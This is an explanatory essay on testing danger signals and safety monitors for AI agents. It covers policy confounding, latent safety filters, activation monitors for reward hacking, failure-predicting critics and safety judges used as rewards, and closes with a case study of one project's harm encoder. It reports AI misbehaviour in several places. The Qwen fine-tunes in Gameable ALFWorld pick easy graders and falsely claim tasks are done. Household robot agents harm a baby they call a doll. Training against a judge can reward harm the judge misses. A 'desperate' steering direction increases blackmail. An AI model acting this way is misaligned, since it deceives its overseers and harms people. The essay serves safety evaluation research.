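An agent's own routine can make an unreliable cue look reliable. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits* (2023). In their main example, an agent at the entrance to a maze sees a green or purple light that shows which of two goals gives a reward of 1 and which gives −1. The agent sees the light only once, but after training it always takes one route when the light is green and the other when it is purple. Once it is on a route, its location reveals the color, so the network can ignore the light instead of remembering it, without losing any reward.

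The researchers then added ice that made the agent slip from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a method that learns only from the current policy's experience, no longer reliably chose the correct goal.

A danger signal can fail in the same way. Suppose the wrong goal is a pit, and a safety critic learns from the trained agent's episodes. The agent never falls in, so the critic learns that the risk is close to zero on both routes. After a slip, an agent that relies only on its location will walk into the pit, so its policy risk is 1 while the signal is still near zero.

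In the formal definition, Φ(s) is the part of state s that the network uses. A policy π confounds it if, for some state and action a,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same mismatch affects predictions of the next state. The left side is the reward when the policy itself has brought the agent to a state with these features. On the right, "do" means that someone sets the features by hand, which allows any state that shares them. At the green goal, the left side is 1, because the agent goes there only after a green light. An agent placed there by hand could receive either 1 or −1.

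Varied experience reduces the problem. DQN, which also learns from stored past experience, kept finding the correct goal when it stored 100,000 steps. When it stored only 10,000, nearly all from recent and similar behaviour, it got worse. Replacing 20 percent of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also worked in the maze, but it was not enough in a task where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door. These are very simple grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings.

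Srinivasan and colleagues trained their safety critic only on experience from the current, filtered policy. This keeps the critic's score relevant to that policy, but the narrower range of experience can lead to policy confounding. A tester can check for confounding by starting the agent in states it rarely reaches on its own and comparing the signal with restart rollouts from those states.

### Hazards the sensors cannot show

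Varied experience doesn't help if an agent's sensors can't detect any sign of the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* tests *latent safety filters*, which use a world model to check a robot's planned actions and switch to a backup if the predicted danger is too high. The researchers distinguish an *estimation gap*, in which the robot can't tell whether it is in danger now, from a *prediction gap*, in which it can recognise a harm but can't foresee it.

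One experiment created an estimation gap by having a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72°C, but an ordinary color camera gives little indication of temperature. A filter with an added infrared camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the color-only filter left it on the hotplate in 85 percent of trials. The color-only filter's alarm often came early, but its backup policy had not learned that lifting the pan would help. A tester therefore has to check the alarm and the response separately.

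The researchers used *mutual information* to measure how much each camera reveals about safety:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here Y is the label (safe or unsafe), X is the image, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is how much the image reduces uncertainty about safety. The estimate was 0.22 of the maximum for color images and 0.80 for infrared. Ordinary accuracy differed much less, at 87 percent for color and 97 percent for infrared, because it gave most weight to the more common label. With the two labels weighted equally, accuracy was 63 percent for color and 98 percent for infrared.

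In another version, the world model received only color images but had to predict infrared ones during training. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though at widely varying temperatures and often earlier than necessary. The model apparently learned to predict the effect of lifting but still couldn't estimate how hot the wax was.

To test the prediction gap, the researchers had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that might contain rice. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the color-only model predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor added, this happened only once. After the researchers reset the alarm thresholds, as described earlier, both controllers spilled rice from the filled bottle in 14 percent of trials. But the color-only controller also blocked 82 percent of attempts to pour from an empty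 bottle, compared with 40 percent with the touch sensor. The new threshold made the color-only controller safer by making it more cautious, but the controller still lacked information about whether the bottle held rice.

World models can also be wrong about hazards that the sensors do detect. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that world models can predict overly safe outcomes in unfamiliar situations, which can make latent safety filters miss even known types of failure. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes making the filter more cautious when recent predictions have been wrong. That may not help with the wax, because the color images could match the predictions while the temperature rises. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that an encoder can meet its training objective while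 discarding information needed for control. A safety guarantee about the latent variables therefore may not hold for the real system.

### Reward-hack activations in models that act

A signal that works while a language model writes text may mean something different when the model acts. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tested this in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* with a monitor for reward hacking. They fine-tuned versions of the language model Qwen on harmless data, on examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures of the two. The monitor turns a model's activations into a score between 0 and 1. Its classifier had learned to distinguish the version trained only on harmless data from the one trained only on reward hacking.

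Most of the evidence comes from Gameable ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The researchers added opportunities to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that a task was complete. They also used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the risk was a poor purchase. They took the risk labels from the model's next action or its outcome, so the labels did not depend on the monitor's output. They split the data by whole episodes.

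In ALFWorld, 53 percent of steps preceded a bad action, meaning an invalid, backward or otherwise undesirable one. Activation alone gave an AUPRC only 0.020 above this base rate. Entropy, which here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, gave one 0.102 above it. Combining all the internal features with context, such as the step number and the previous type of action, gave one 0.164 above it. A supervisor who checked the fifth of steps ranked riskiest by activation alone would catch 20 percent of bad actions, the same as by checking at random. With the combined features, they would catch 31 percent.

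Activation was more useful for predicting explicit cheating. Alone, it raised AUPRC by 0.109 above a base rate of 0.025, and the full combination raised it by about the same amount, 0.111. But only 184 of the 7,322 steps preceded a cheating action, so small differences between methods mean little. The versions of Qwen also cheated at very different rates.

| Training data | Average activation score | Cheating actions |
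|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| 5% reward hacking | 0.82 | 0.7% |
| 10% reward hacking | 0.28 | 4.9% |
| 50% reward hacking | 0.89 | 45.0% |
| Reward hacking only | 0.97 | 1.9% |

The version with the highest activation cheated far less than the one trained on an even mixture. Some actions may have been counted twice in the 45 percent figure, because it would mean 274 cheating actions from that version alone, more than the 184 cases in the prediction test. Halving all the rates would not change their order.

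The mismatch arises partly because the monitor's classifier learned to recognise the version trained only on reward hacking, so this version scores highest however it acts. A high-scoring version also can't cheat if the environment gives it no opportunity.

Wilhelm and Kao also steered the models against the reward-hack direction. Steering at every step reduced the reward that the mixed versions gained without completing the task. Steering only when a score crossed a threshold worked less consistently. The direction therefore seems to influence behaviour in some versions, but activation did not always rise before a risky action. The WebShop results add little evidence because Qwen made only 30 bad purchases there.

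### Recognising hard tasks is not recognising failing runs

The versions of Qwen cheat at such different rates that a score could seem to predict cheating just by identifying which version is running. Differences between tasks create the same problem for failure predictors. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives each run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50 because it gives every attempt the same score.

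In the benchmarks the researchers analysed, more than 99.93 percent of the pairs compared in the overall AUROC came from different tasks or different models. A predictor based only on difficulty achieved an overall AUROC of 0.945. Within a task, real monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in a run, though they improved later.

Whether a signal is good enough depends on its use. A difficulty score can help someone decide which tasks deserve more computation, but deciding whether to stop a run requires knowing how that run differs from other attempts at the same task. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed runs with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early helped only once the signal's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

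### When prevented harms vanish from the record

When people act on a correct alarm and prevent the harm, they can also remove the evidence that the alarm was correct. Suppose an alarm sounds in 100 of 1,000 runs. Without intervention, 50 of those 100 runs would end in harm, as would 9 of the other 900. If people act on every alarm and prevent 90 percent of the harms it predicts, the record will show harm in only 5 of the 100 runs with an alarm, and still in 9 of the other 900.

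| | No intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Harms after an alarm | 50 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Harms without an alarm | 9 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Precision | 50% | 5% |
| Recall | 85% | 36% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The signal is the same in both columns, but the intervention prevented 45 harms, so a tester who saw only the second column would conclude that 95 of the 100 alarms were false. If the intervention had prevented all 50 harms, the AUROC would be 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

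*The early warning paradox* (Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely example from King's College Hospital in London. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of severe bleeding, which doctors can treat. In the hospital's records, haemoglobin predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance, while age, which doctors can't treat, was a much stronger predictor. The researchers attribute haemoglobin's poor result to successful treatment. But the result would look the same if haemoglobin had no predictive value even without treatment, so the records alone can't show which explanation is correct.

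The reverse can also happen, as in a hypothetical case from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). A model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 percent chance of survival. The hospital reserves a form of life support for patients with at least a 10 percent chance, so the patient doesn't receive it and dies. Once retrained on such cases, the model predicts no chance of survival for similar patients. Similarly, a supervisor who abandons every flagged run and records it as a failure will make every alarm look correct.

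*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm patients in this way and still have good discrimination. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions, because using it did not change outcomes. Steady calibration is therefore not evidence that an alarm prevents harm.

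In a simulator, a tester can measure the policy risk that the signal was supposed to predict by running rollouts from the state in which the alarm sounded, with the intervention switched off. Comparing these with rollouts in which the intervention is switched on shows how much harm it prevents. The tester should also run rollouts from states without an alarm to find hazards that the signal missed.

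When testers can't replay the same situation with and without an intervention, they can act on a random selection of alarms and compare the results, provided that withholding the intervention is ethical. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole hospitals, units or teams to work with or without the model. Such a trial shows whether using the model improves patients' outcomes, but it can take years.

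Existing records can sometimes replace a trial. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) estimates how well a model would have performed if nobody, or everybody, had received treatment. To estimate performance without treatment, the method stops counting each patient when treatment begins and gives more weight to similar patients who remain untreated. If one in four similar patients stays untreated, that patient counts as four. The records must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They must also include some untreated patients of every kind, so the method can't assess a controller that intervenes after every alarm.

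### Accurate prediction can make results worse

Choosing actions by learned risk estimates helped in some of Prasad's games and did harm in others. Acting on a signal can make an agent fail more often even when the signal predicts failure well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to predict whether an agent would fail its task. The critic's AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When it estimated the chance of failure at above 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning.

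On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, these interventions reduced the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64 percent to 38.5 percent at best, a loss of about 26 percentage points. The same agent lost at least 30 points on GAIA, a test of general assistant skills, but that result comes from only 30 tasks. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost at most 4 points on HotPotQA.

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded. Let p be the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it disrupts. The change in the success rate is

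$$\Delta = pr - (1-p)d$$

The intervention's net effect is positive only if the failure rate p is greater than d/(r + d). The researchers estimate all three rates before deployment by running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention. They recommend using it only if p exceeds this threshold by a safety margin.

For the agent Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, which gives a threshold of 82 percent. The agent failed 89 percent of the pilot tasks, so the test predicted a benefit. As predicted, the best intervention raised success on the full set of 202 tasks, from 5.8 to 8.6 percent. The test's estimates are rough, however, because one run through 50 tasks with an 11 percent success rate gives only about five successes from which to estimate disruption. Vasudev and colleagues did not test whether pilot results carry over to another kind of task.

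The researchers estimate that even a critic that predicted failure perfectly would have added only 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57 percent of the time without intervention, 51 percent with the critic's interventions, and 49 percent with random interventions at the same rate. Most of the damage thus came from interrupting the agent at all, and nearly all of it came from interruptions in the first two steps. The critic's AUROC of 0.94 may partly reflect task difficulty, because its 1,372 test samples came from just 21 tasks.

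Medical alarms have had similar problems. Ellis and colleagues describe two randomised trials in which alerts for acute kidney injury changed what doctors did but did not improve patients' outcomes. In one trial, mortality at non-teaching hospitals was 15.6 percent with the alerts and 8.6 percent without them.

### Training against a harm signal

Designers can also train an agent to keep a danger signal low, but this rewards undetected harm as much as safer behaviour. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Jev, a commercial safety judge that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. Before training, Jev confidently rated 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe, but never confidently rated a safe response as harmful.

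The researchers then trained chat models with a reward that fell as Jev's estimated probability of harm rose. They used separate reference models to track missed harm, meaning harmful responses that Jev rated very unlikely to be harmful. Missed harm fell in all 11 runs, but the fall was statistically significant in only seven. In the main run with Llama, it fell from 1.48 to 0.54 percent of responses to harmful requests. However, it usually made up a growing share of the remaining harm, because training removed detectable harm faster. A tester who looked only at this share would wrongly conclude that missed harm was increasing.

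Converting Jev's probability into an all-or-nothing reward, with no other change, reversed the result. Missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two Llama runs. Scores on a standard safety benchmark still improved, so that benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

These measurements depend on the reference models, which probably overstate missed harm. One reference model had flagged every response in an audited sample as unsafe or controversial, but people judged only 13 percent of them to be harmful. Lee and colleagues recommend using two reference models and a human audit, and repeating the checks whenever the judge changes.

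### Simulated and real exposure

Many of these tests require a simulator, and exposure in a simulator can differ from exposure in the real world. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested robot controllers in 91 hazardous household scenes and 12 safe ones. The simulator has no fire, heat or breakage. It records exposures as harm, such as a tissue box resting on a lit burner or a closed medicine bottle standing within a baby's reach, although no fire or poisoning has occurred. Human annotators agreed with the simulator's classifications in 98 of 100 episodes, but they were watching the same simulated scenes, so their agreement doesn't show how often real harm would follow.

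An agent may also behave differently if it treats the scene as artificial. When the prompt did not say the scene was real, language-model agents often called the baby a doll and continued with the task. With the main prompt, which did say so, agents caused harm in 37.4 percent of hazardous episodes. A stronger reminder that people and animals were living beings reduced this to 30.4 percent. The reminder also prompts agents to look for potential victims, so belief in the scene may not explain the whole difference.

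An agent's answers about a hazard don't reliably predict how it will act. When asked directly, ten of the twelve language-model agents judged more than 87 percent of the hazardous instructions risky, but only two refused in more than 70 percent of episodes when they controlled the robot. A danger signal validated on an agent's answers should therefore be tested again while the agent is acting.

A low rate of harm can reflect a lack of skill. The agent based on Qwen3-VL-235B caused harm in 2.9 percent of hazardous episodes, but it completed only 8 percent of the safe tasks. Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5, a model that controls robots directly, on demonstrations without hazards. Fine-tuning raised its completion rate on safe tasks from 19 to 39 percent and its rate of harm from 19 to 35 percent. A danger signal calibrated on the less capable version would probably understate the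 risk from the more capable one, even in identical scenes.

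## What a variable called harm or fear does and does not show

A danger signal called "fear" keeps that name even after a tester discovers that it tracks dark patches on the floor, or that it understates the risk once the agent becomes more capable. Someone who knows only the name is likely to assume far more than the tests have shown.

### Five claims about one variable

If a robot's network contains a variable called "harm", people who rely on it could be making any of five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

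| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| It correlates with a hazard | Readings and hazard measurements from held-out episodes, compared with a time-only baseline | Harm may not follow high readings |
| It predicts harm | Readings taken before the outcome, checked against later harms or restart rollouts | The readings may depend on something that merely accompanies the hazard |
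| It responds to the hazard itself | Scenes that separate the hazard from its usual appearance | The agent may not use the variable |
| It drives avoidance | Changes to the variable within its natural range that change what the agent does | The avoidance may be a fixed reflex |
| It amounts to understanding or feeling danger | For understanding, sensible behaviour around unfamiliar hazards; for feeling, there is no agreed test | |

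A variable can correlate with a hazard without predicting harm. A signal that measures closeness to a ledge will be high when the robot is beside the ledge, even if a railing prevents it from falling. A variable can also predict harm without responding to the hazard. If the robot stumbles more often when its battery is low, the battery reading will predict falls into a pit, but it won't change when someone fills the pit in.

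A variable that responds to the hazard may still have no effect on behaviour, just as the needle of a fuel gauge tracks the fuel level without affecting the engine. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) study how the language model Gemma-2-9B-it chooses between options described as painful or pleasant. They use linear probes to map where the model holds information about pain and pleasure, and causal tests to look for where it uses that information.

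Avoiding a hazard also doesn't require understanding it. In a fire sprinkler, heat bursts a glass bulb, which releases the water. The bulb responds to the hazard and causes a protective action without understanding fire. Avoidance doesn't even require a response to the real hazard, since a robot could swerve around every painted patch and still fall into a covered pit.

A tester could check some parts of the robot's understanding, such as whether it treats a new kind of hole as dangerous after watching a ball drop into it, or stops treating a ledge as dangerous once there is a railing. Feeling is much harder to establish, even in living tissue. The Scientist's *Neural Assembloids Recreate a Key Pain Sensing Circuit in a Dish* describes a pain-sensing circuit that researchers grew from nerve cells. One expert, Bannister, says such tissue can't model the experience of pain because it lacks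 the pathway through which the brain influences the spinal cord.

### Names and construct validity

In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Drew McDermott criticised programmers for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce, such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He called these names *wishful mnemonics*. He suggested they give the part a meaningless label, such as G0034, and see whether they could still persuade anyone that G0034 implemented some part of understanding.

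The same substitution works for danger signals. If a variable called "harm" is renamed G0034, the statement "G0034 correlates with hazard proximity at 0.9" is still informative, but "the agent consults G0034 before every action" is no longer reassuring, because the reassurance came from the word "harm".

Psychologists apply a related standard, *construct validity*, to measures of things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. An anxiety questionnaire has construct validity if its scores behave as the theory of anxiety predicts. The scores should agree with other measures of anxiety and differ from measures of sadness or tiredness. A variable called "fear" should agree with several independent measures of danger, such as crashes, near misses and restart rollouts, and should respond less to novelty, elapsed time or low reward than to danger. A variable that rises as much for a harmless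 surprise as for a pit would be better named "surprise".

### How to find a harm variable that is not there

A network may have thousands of latent variables, and a tester who searches all of them for the best match to a hazard can find a strong correlation by chance. Suppose there are 20 independent episodes and each variable has one normally distributed value per episode. A variable unrelated to the hazard then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a correlation stronger than 0.68 in either direction, so a search through 1,000 unrelated variables will find one such correlation on average. The tester should therefore choose the variable using one set of episodes and report its correlation on another. The same applies to choosing the best layer, training run or threshold.

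Probes can also mislead, because a probe is itself a trained model and may learn the answer instead of reading it from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a *control task*, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same throughout the data. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of the language model ELMo had low selectivity.

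To check whether a probe is memorising positions, a tester can label each grid cell "dangerous" or "safe" at random and train the probe on those labels. If it scores 95 percent on the real hazards and 90 percent on the random ones, most of its accuracy could come from memorisation. The small gap wouldn't prove that the network lacks information about hazards. A simpler probe, or a test on new grid layouts, could settle whether it does.

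Individual latent variables also have no unique meaning unless something in the network or its training fixes one. Suppose a layer computes a list of numbers z, and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix R,

$$Wz = (WR^{-1})(Rz)$$

If a network computes internal variables z and multiplies them by a matrix W, another network can compute Rz, where R is any invertible matrix, and multiply it by WR⁻¹ to get exactly the same output. For example, one network might store hazard proximity p and speed v as separate variables, while another stores (p + v)/√2 and (p − v)/√2 and behaves identically. If p and v are uncorrelated and have equal variance, both of the second network's variables correlate with proximity at 0.71. A tester might call either one "harm", but raising it would also change the network's estimate of speed.

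Real networks usually have less freedom than this, because many of them apply a nonlinear function to each variable separately. Training an output on labels also fixes its meaning, so a safety critic's output doesn't have this problem. When no label fixes a variable's meaning, testers should retrain the network several times and check whether the same role reappears, possibly at a different position.

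Labels bring their own risk, because a close match between a network's output and the labels it trained on shows only that training worked.

### The harm encoder in REE

REE (Recursive Ethical Engine) is a useful case because its records are unusually open. Daniel Golden, a psychiatrist, develops it alone under the name Latent Fields. Its agent moves around a small simulated grid with hazards and resources.

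Latent Fields' *SD-010* (2026) describes the harm encoder, whose input is the density of hazards in the agent's view, weighted by how close they are. Golden trains the encoder on proximity labels, so it learns to encode hazard proximity, which its input already contains. The part of the agent that evaluates actions then uses the encoder's output, a latent variable called z_harm.

On the project's pages, 0.914 appears both as a correlation (r) and as the share of variance explained (r²). Latent Fields' registry of claims and experiments shows that these are separate results for different components.

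| Experiment | What it measured | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXQ-056 | Encoder output before the proximity labels were added | 1.0 in every kind of state | Fail |
| EXQ-058b | Correlation after training on proximity labels | r = 0.973 | Pass |
| EXQ-058c | Difference in output between kinds of state on a crowded grid | 0.036 (0.05 required) | Fail |
| EXQ-056c | Correlation in a repeat test of the encoder | r = 0.914 | Pass |
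| EXQ-195 | Prediction of the harm variable one step ahead | r² = 0.914 | Fail |

The encoder's result is r = 0.914, so it accounts for about 84 percent of the variance. This confirms that the input reached the encoder and that its output still carried proximity information. This was worth checking because the first version received a constant or saturated input and failed completely. In a later experiment, the proximity stream's correlation with hazards was lower, at 0.60.

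The result doesn't show that the encoder measures harm. Two agents could stand next to the same hazard, one about to walk into it and the other about to walk away. Their inputs would be the same, and so would z_harm, although their policy risks would be very different.

An independent test would check whether z_harm predicts the results of restart rollouts better than the raw input does. If the input alone did as well, the encoder would have added nothing. The tester could also introduce a hazard that the input doesn't register, to see what the agent misses, or something harmless that looks dangerous, to see whether z_harm follows damage or only appearance.

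Results from the crowded grid hint at what such tests might find. The encoder's average output there was 0.629 even in states without a hazard event, because the agent was nearly always close to some hazard. In EXQ-058b, the average had been 0.014 in such states, 0.726 when the agent approached a hazard and 0.987 on contact. Golden calls the 0.712 difference between the no-event and approach averages a "calibration gap", although it measures discrimination, not calibration.

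The r² of 0.914 measures how well a forward model predicts the harm variable's next value from its current value and the agent's action. *What if harm avoidance were structural rather than learned?*, an essay on the project, presents this as evidence about "harm prediction from action". But the model predicts the encoder's own next reading, which changes little between steps because proximity changes slowly. Successive readings correlate at about 0.9, according to Latent Fields' *ARC-033* (2026), so repeating the last reading would give an r² of about 0.8. On that basis, the forward model explains about 57 percent of the change from one step to the next, which is real learning but much less than 91 percent. Another run, which measured the change directly, gave 64 percent.

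EXQ-195 was meant to show how much harm the agent's own action had caused, but it failed because the measured difference had the wrong sign in all four runs. The registry records the failure as a result of incomplete wiring between components, not as evidence against the design. The essay acknowledges that this kind of attribution still needs experimental support.

### Why REE separates harm from the world state

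Golden's reasons for giving harm its own pathway are mostly practical. REE keeps a record of how the agent's actions have changed the world. If the world state also contained hazard proximity, this record would become a map of hazards, including ones the agent had nothing to do with. Mixing the two would also make it harder to predict what a different action would have changed.

One correction removes the effects of the agent's own movement from what it sees. Applied to a harm signal, it would subtract the agent's approach to a hazard, so the reading would fall as the agent got closer. In an experiment that supports this concern, Golden applied the correction to the mixed state, and the standard deviation of the agent's harm predictions fell from 0.108 to 0.008, leaving them almost constant.

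The essay also cites an r² of 0 between the world state and the harm variable as experimental confirmation that they share no information. Because the design withholds hazard proximity from the world encoder, this result mainly confirms that the design was implemented as intended. A predictor that had failed to train would also give an r² of 0.

Another of the essay's arguments is that no action can bypass harm evaluation. Under a neutral name for "harm evaluation", the claim is that every action passes through a network that receives hazard proximity as input. That may well be a useful safeguard, but only against hazards the input registers.

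Some evidence suggests that the pathway affects behaviour. In one experiment, the agent came into contact with hazards about a tenth as often when the harm stream was working. To show that z_harm itself was responsible, a tester would have to patch its activations in a trained agent.

### What REE's failures revealed

Golden's *SD-011* (Latent Fields, 2026) splits the harm pathway into two streams, following research on human pain. The "sensory-discriminative" stream carries immediate proximity. The "affective-motivational" stream was meant to carry accumulated threat, and its input was originally a slow moving average of proximity.

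At first, the affective stream gave lower readings with more hazards (0.392) than with fewer (0.425). Golden traced the fault to the simulator, which divided each proximity by the highest value on the hazard map. Overlapping hazards raised that highest value and so lowered the readings. Comparing two levels of hazard exposed the fault, but no correlation between the encoder and its own input could have, because the input was wrong. Golden then corrected the simulator, and a later check of the signal passed.

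The streams also turned out to be nearly the same. Latent Fields' *SD-022* (2026) reports that the proximity stream predicted the affective one with an r² of 0.996. An earlier experiment had been taken to validate the separation, partly because the streams correlated at only 0.078. The experiments used different versions, so the results may not conflict. But a low correlation is weak evidence of independence. For example, if x is spread evenly around zero, x and x² have no correlation, although x completely determines x².

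Latent Fields' *SD-019* (2026) tries to remove the duplication between the two vectors by penalizing them for pointing in similar directions. This may not work, because latent axes can rotate. For example, if p is proximity, the vectors (p, 0) and (0, p) are perpendicular and incur no penalty, but they contain the same information.

The redesign in *SD-022* is more promising. The affective stream now receives the damage to the agent's four limbs, which builds up when the agent moves into hazards and heals slowly. An agent with a damaged limb in a safe place should have a high affective reading and almost no proximity reading, while an undamaged agent next to a hazard should show the reverse. Golden set a pass mark in advance, requiring an r² below 0.5 when the proximity stream is used to predict the affective one.

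The affective variable has kept the label z_harm_a through these changes. Latent Fields' *SD-020* (2026) adds an option to train it on surprise, the difference between accumulated and expected harm. Latent Fields' *Affect Primitives* (2026) calls the variable "harm_suffering". A result for the moving average is not evidence about the version based on limb damage, and neither result is evidence about the version based on surprise, so any report of a test on z_harm_a needs to state which version it used.

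After 28 failed experiments, Golden also abandoned a major design, the original method for working out which harms the agent caused (Latent Fields, *Self-Attribution Per Reafferent Stream*, 2026). In one experiment, the three runs contained 1, 156 and 2 hazard events caused by the agent, so in two runs there was almost nothing to measure.

Latent Fields' *Roadmap* (2026) lists about 198 experiments run by early April 2026, of which 51 passed, 123 failed and 22 ended in errors. The experiments tested many different ideas, so these totals aren't a success rate for the harm encoder, but they let readers see how many results there were for each one the project cites. Golden excludes some failures from scoring when he judges that they didn't test the claim. That can be reasonable, but it leaves room for bias, and the registry includes a warning about this risk for two claims about goals.

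Latent Fields' *Documentation Refactoring Changelog* (2026) makes the largest inference from behaviour to mind. In all three runs, a stripped-down agent on a 10-by-10 grid avoided hazards and collected about 4.5 times as much reward as a random one. The changelog calls this the first confirmation of a "minimal functional mind" and compares the agent's design with the brain of a larval zebrafish. The experiment is evidence that the agent learned to navigate and avoid hazards. The comparison with the zebrafish is based on matching the agent's components to brain regions by name and role, and nobody tested whether the agent and the fish process danger in similar ways. The changelog does state that the experiment didn't test deliberate or goal-directed behaviour.

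### Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence

Rathva and colleagues took the opposite approach in the untested framework described earlier, building part of the link between their embedding and harm into its definition. A vector qualifies as an "internal alignment embedding" only if it correlates with *predicted* harm to others. A tester would have to establish that correlation and the assumed link to actual harm before using the vector as a danger signal.

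The training objective rewards agents for keeping the vector short, and the forecasting loss rewards accurate prediction of its next value. A vector that stayed at zero would satisfy both perfectly but carry no information about harm, so some other part of training would have to tie it to measured harm. Golden's essay describes a similar open problem for REE, in which an agent learns to suppress its harm signal instead of avoiding harm.

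Rathva and colleagues state that their alignment embedding is not a claim about emotion or consciousness, although one component of the framework is called "affect-memory coupling". There is much more evidence about REE than about the embedding, including evidence against REE's own designs. The embedding has a mathematical description that someone could now test.

### The case for and against using the names

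A name such as "fear" can be a good summary of what tests have found. Anthropic uses *functional emotions* to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people experiencing an emotion and produced by internal representations of that emotion. It names these representations, which are directions in the model's activations, on several kinds of evidence. The "afraid" direction makes words such as "panic" and "terror" more likely, and it is more active when the model reads a message about a break-in that never mentions fear. Adding the "desperate" direction increased blackmail, as the name would suggest. A label such as "direction 47" would be more cautious, but it would give readers no reason to expect that result.

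Names can also make a theory easier to refute. *Affect Primitives* predicts that once a harm ends, the variable for unpleasantness should fall quickly while the one for suffering stays high. It also predicts that the suffering variable will be higher when the agent can't control the harm, even if the unpleasantness variable is the same. If either prediction fails, Golden will have a reason to change the name.

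An emotion word implies more than anyone has tested. In people, fear usually belongs to someone and lasts for a while. Anthropic found that its emotion directions don't persistently track any one character's state, including the assistant's, although the model can still use earlier readings. The researchers add that the directions probably still reflect some accidental features of the stories used to find them. The word "pain" can also mislead readers about behaviour, since the models that Tagliabue and colleagues steered towards pain chose harmful actions more often.

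Anthropic's researchers state that functional emotions may work quite differently from human ones and don't imply that a model has any subjective experience. Readers can easily miss that disclaimer when someone copies only the label onto a chart or monitoring dashboard, so a label that describes the tested role is safer there. For REE's encoder, the published evidence supports the label "hazard proximity estimate". Calling it "harm prediction" would require showing that it predicts measured outcomes, and calling it "suffering" would require evidence that nobody yet knows how to collect.
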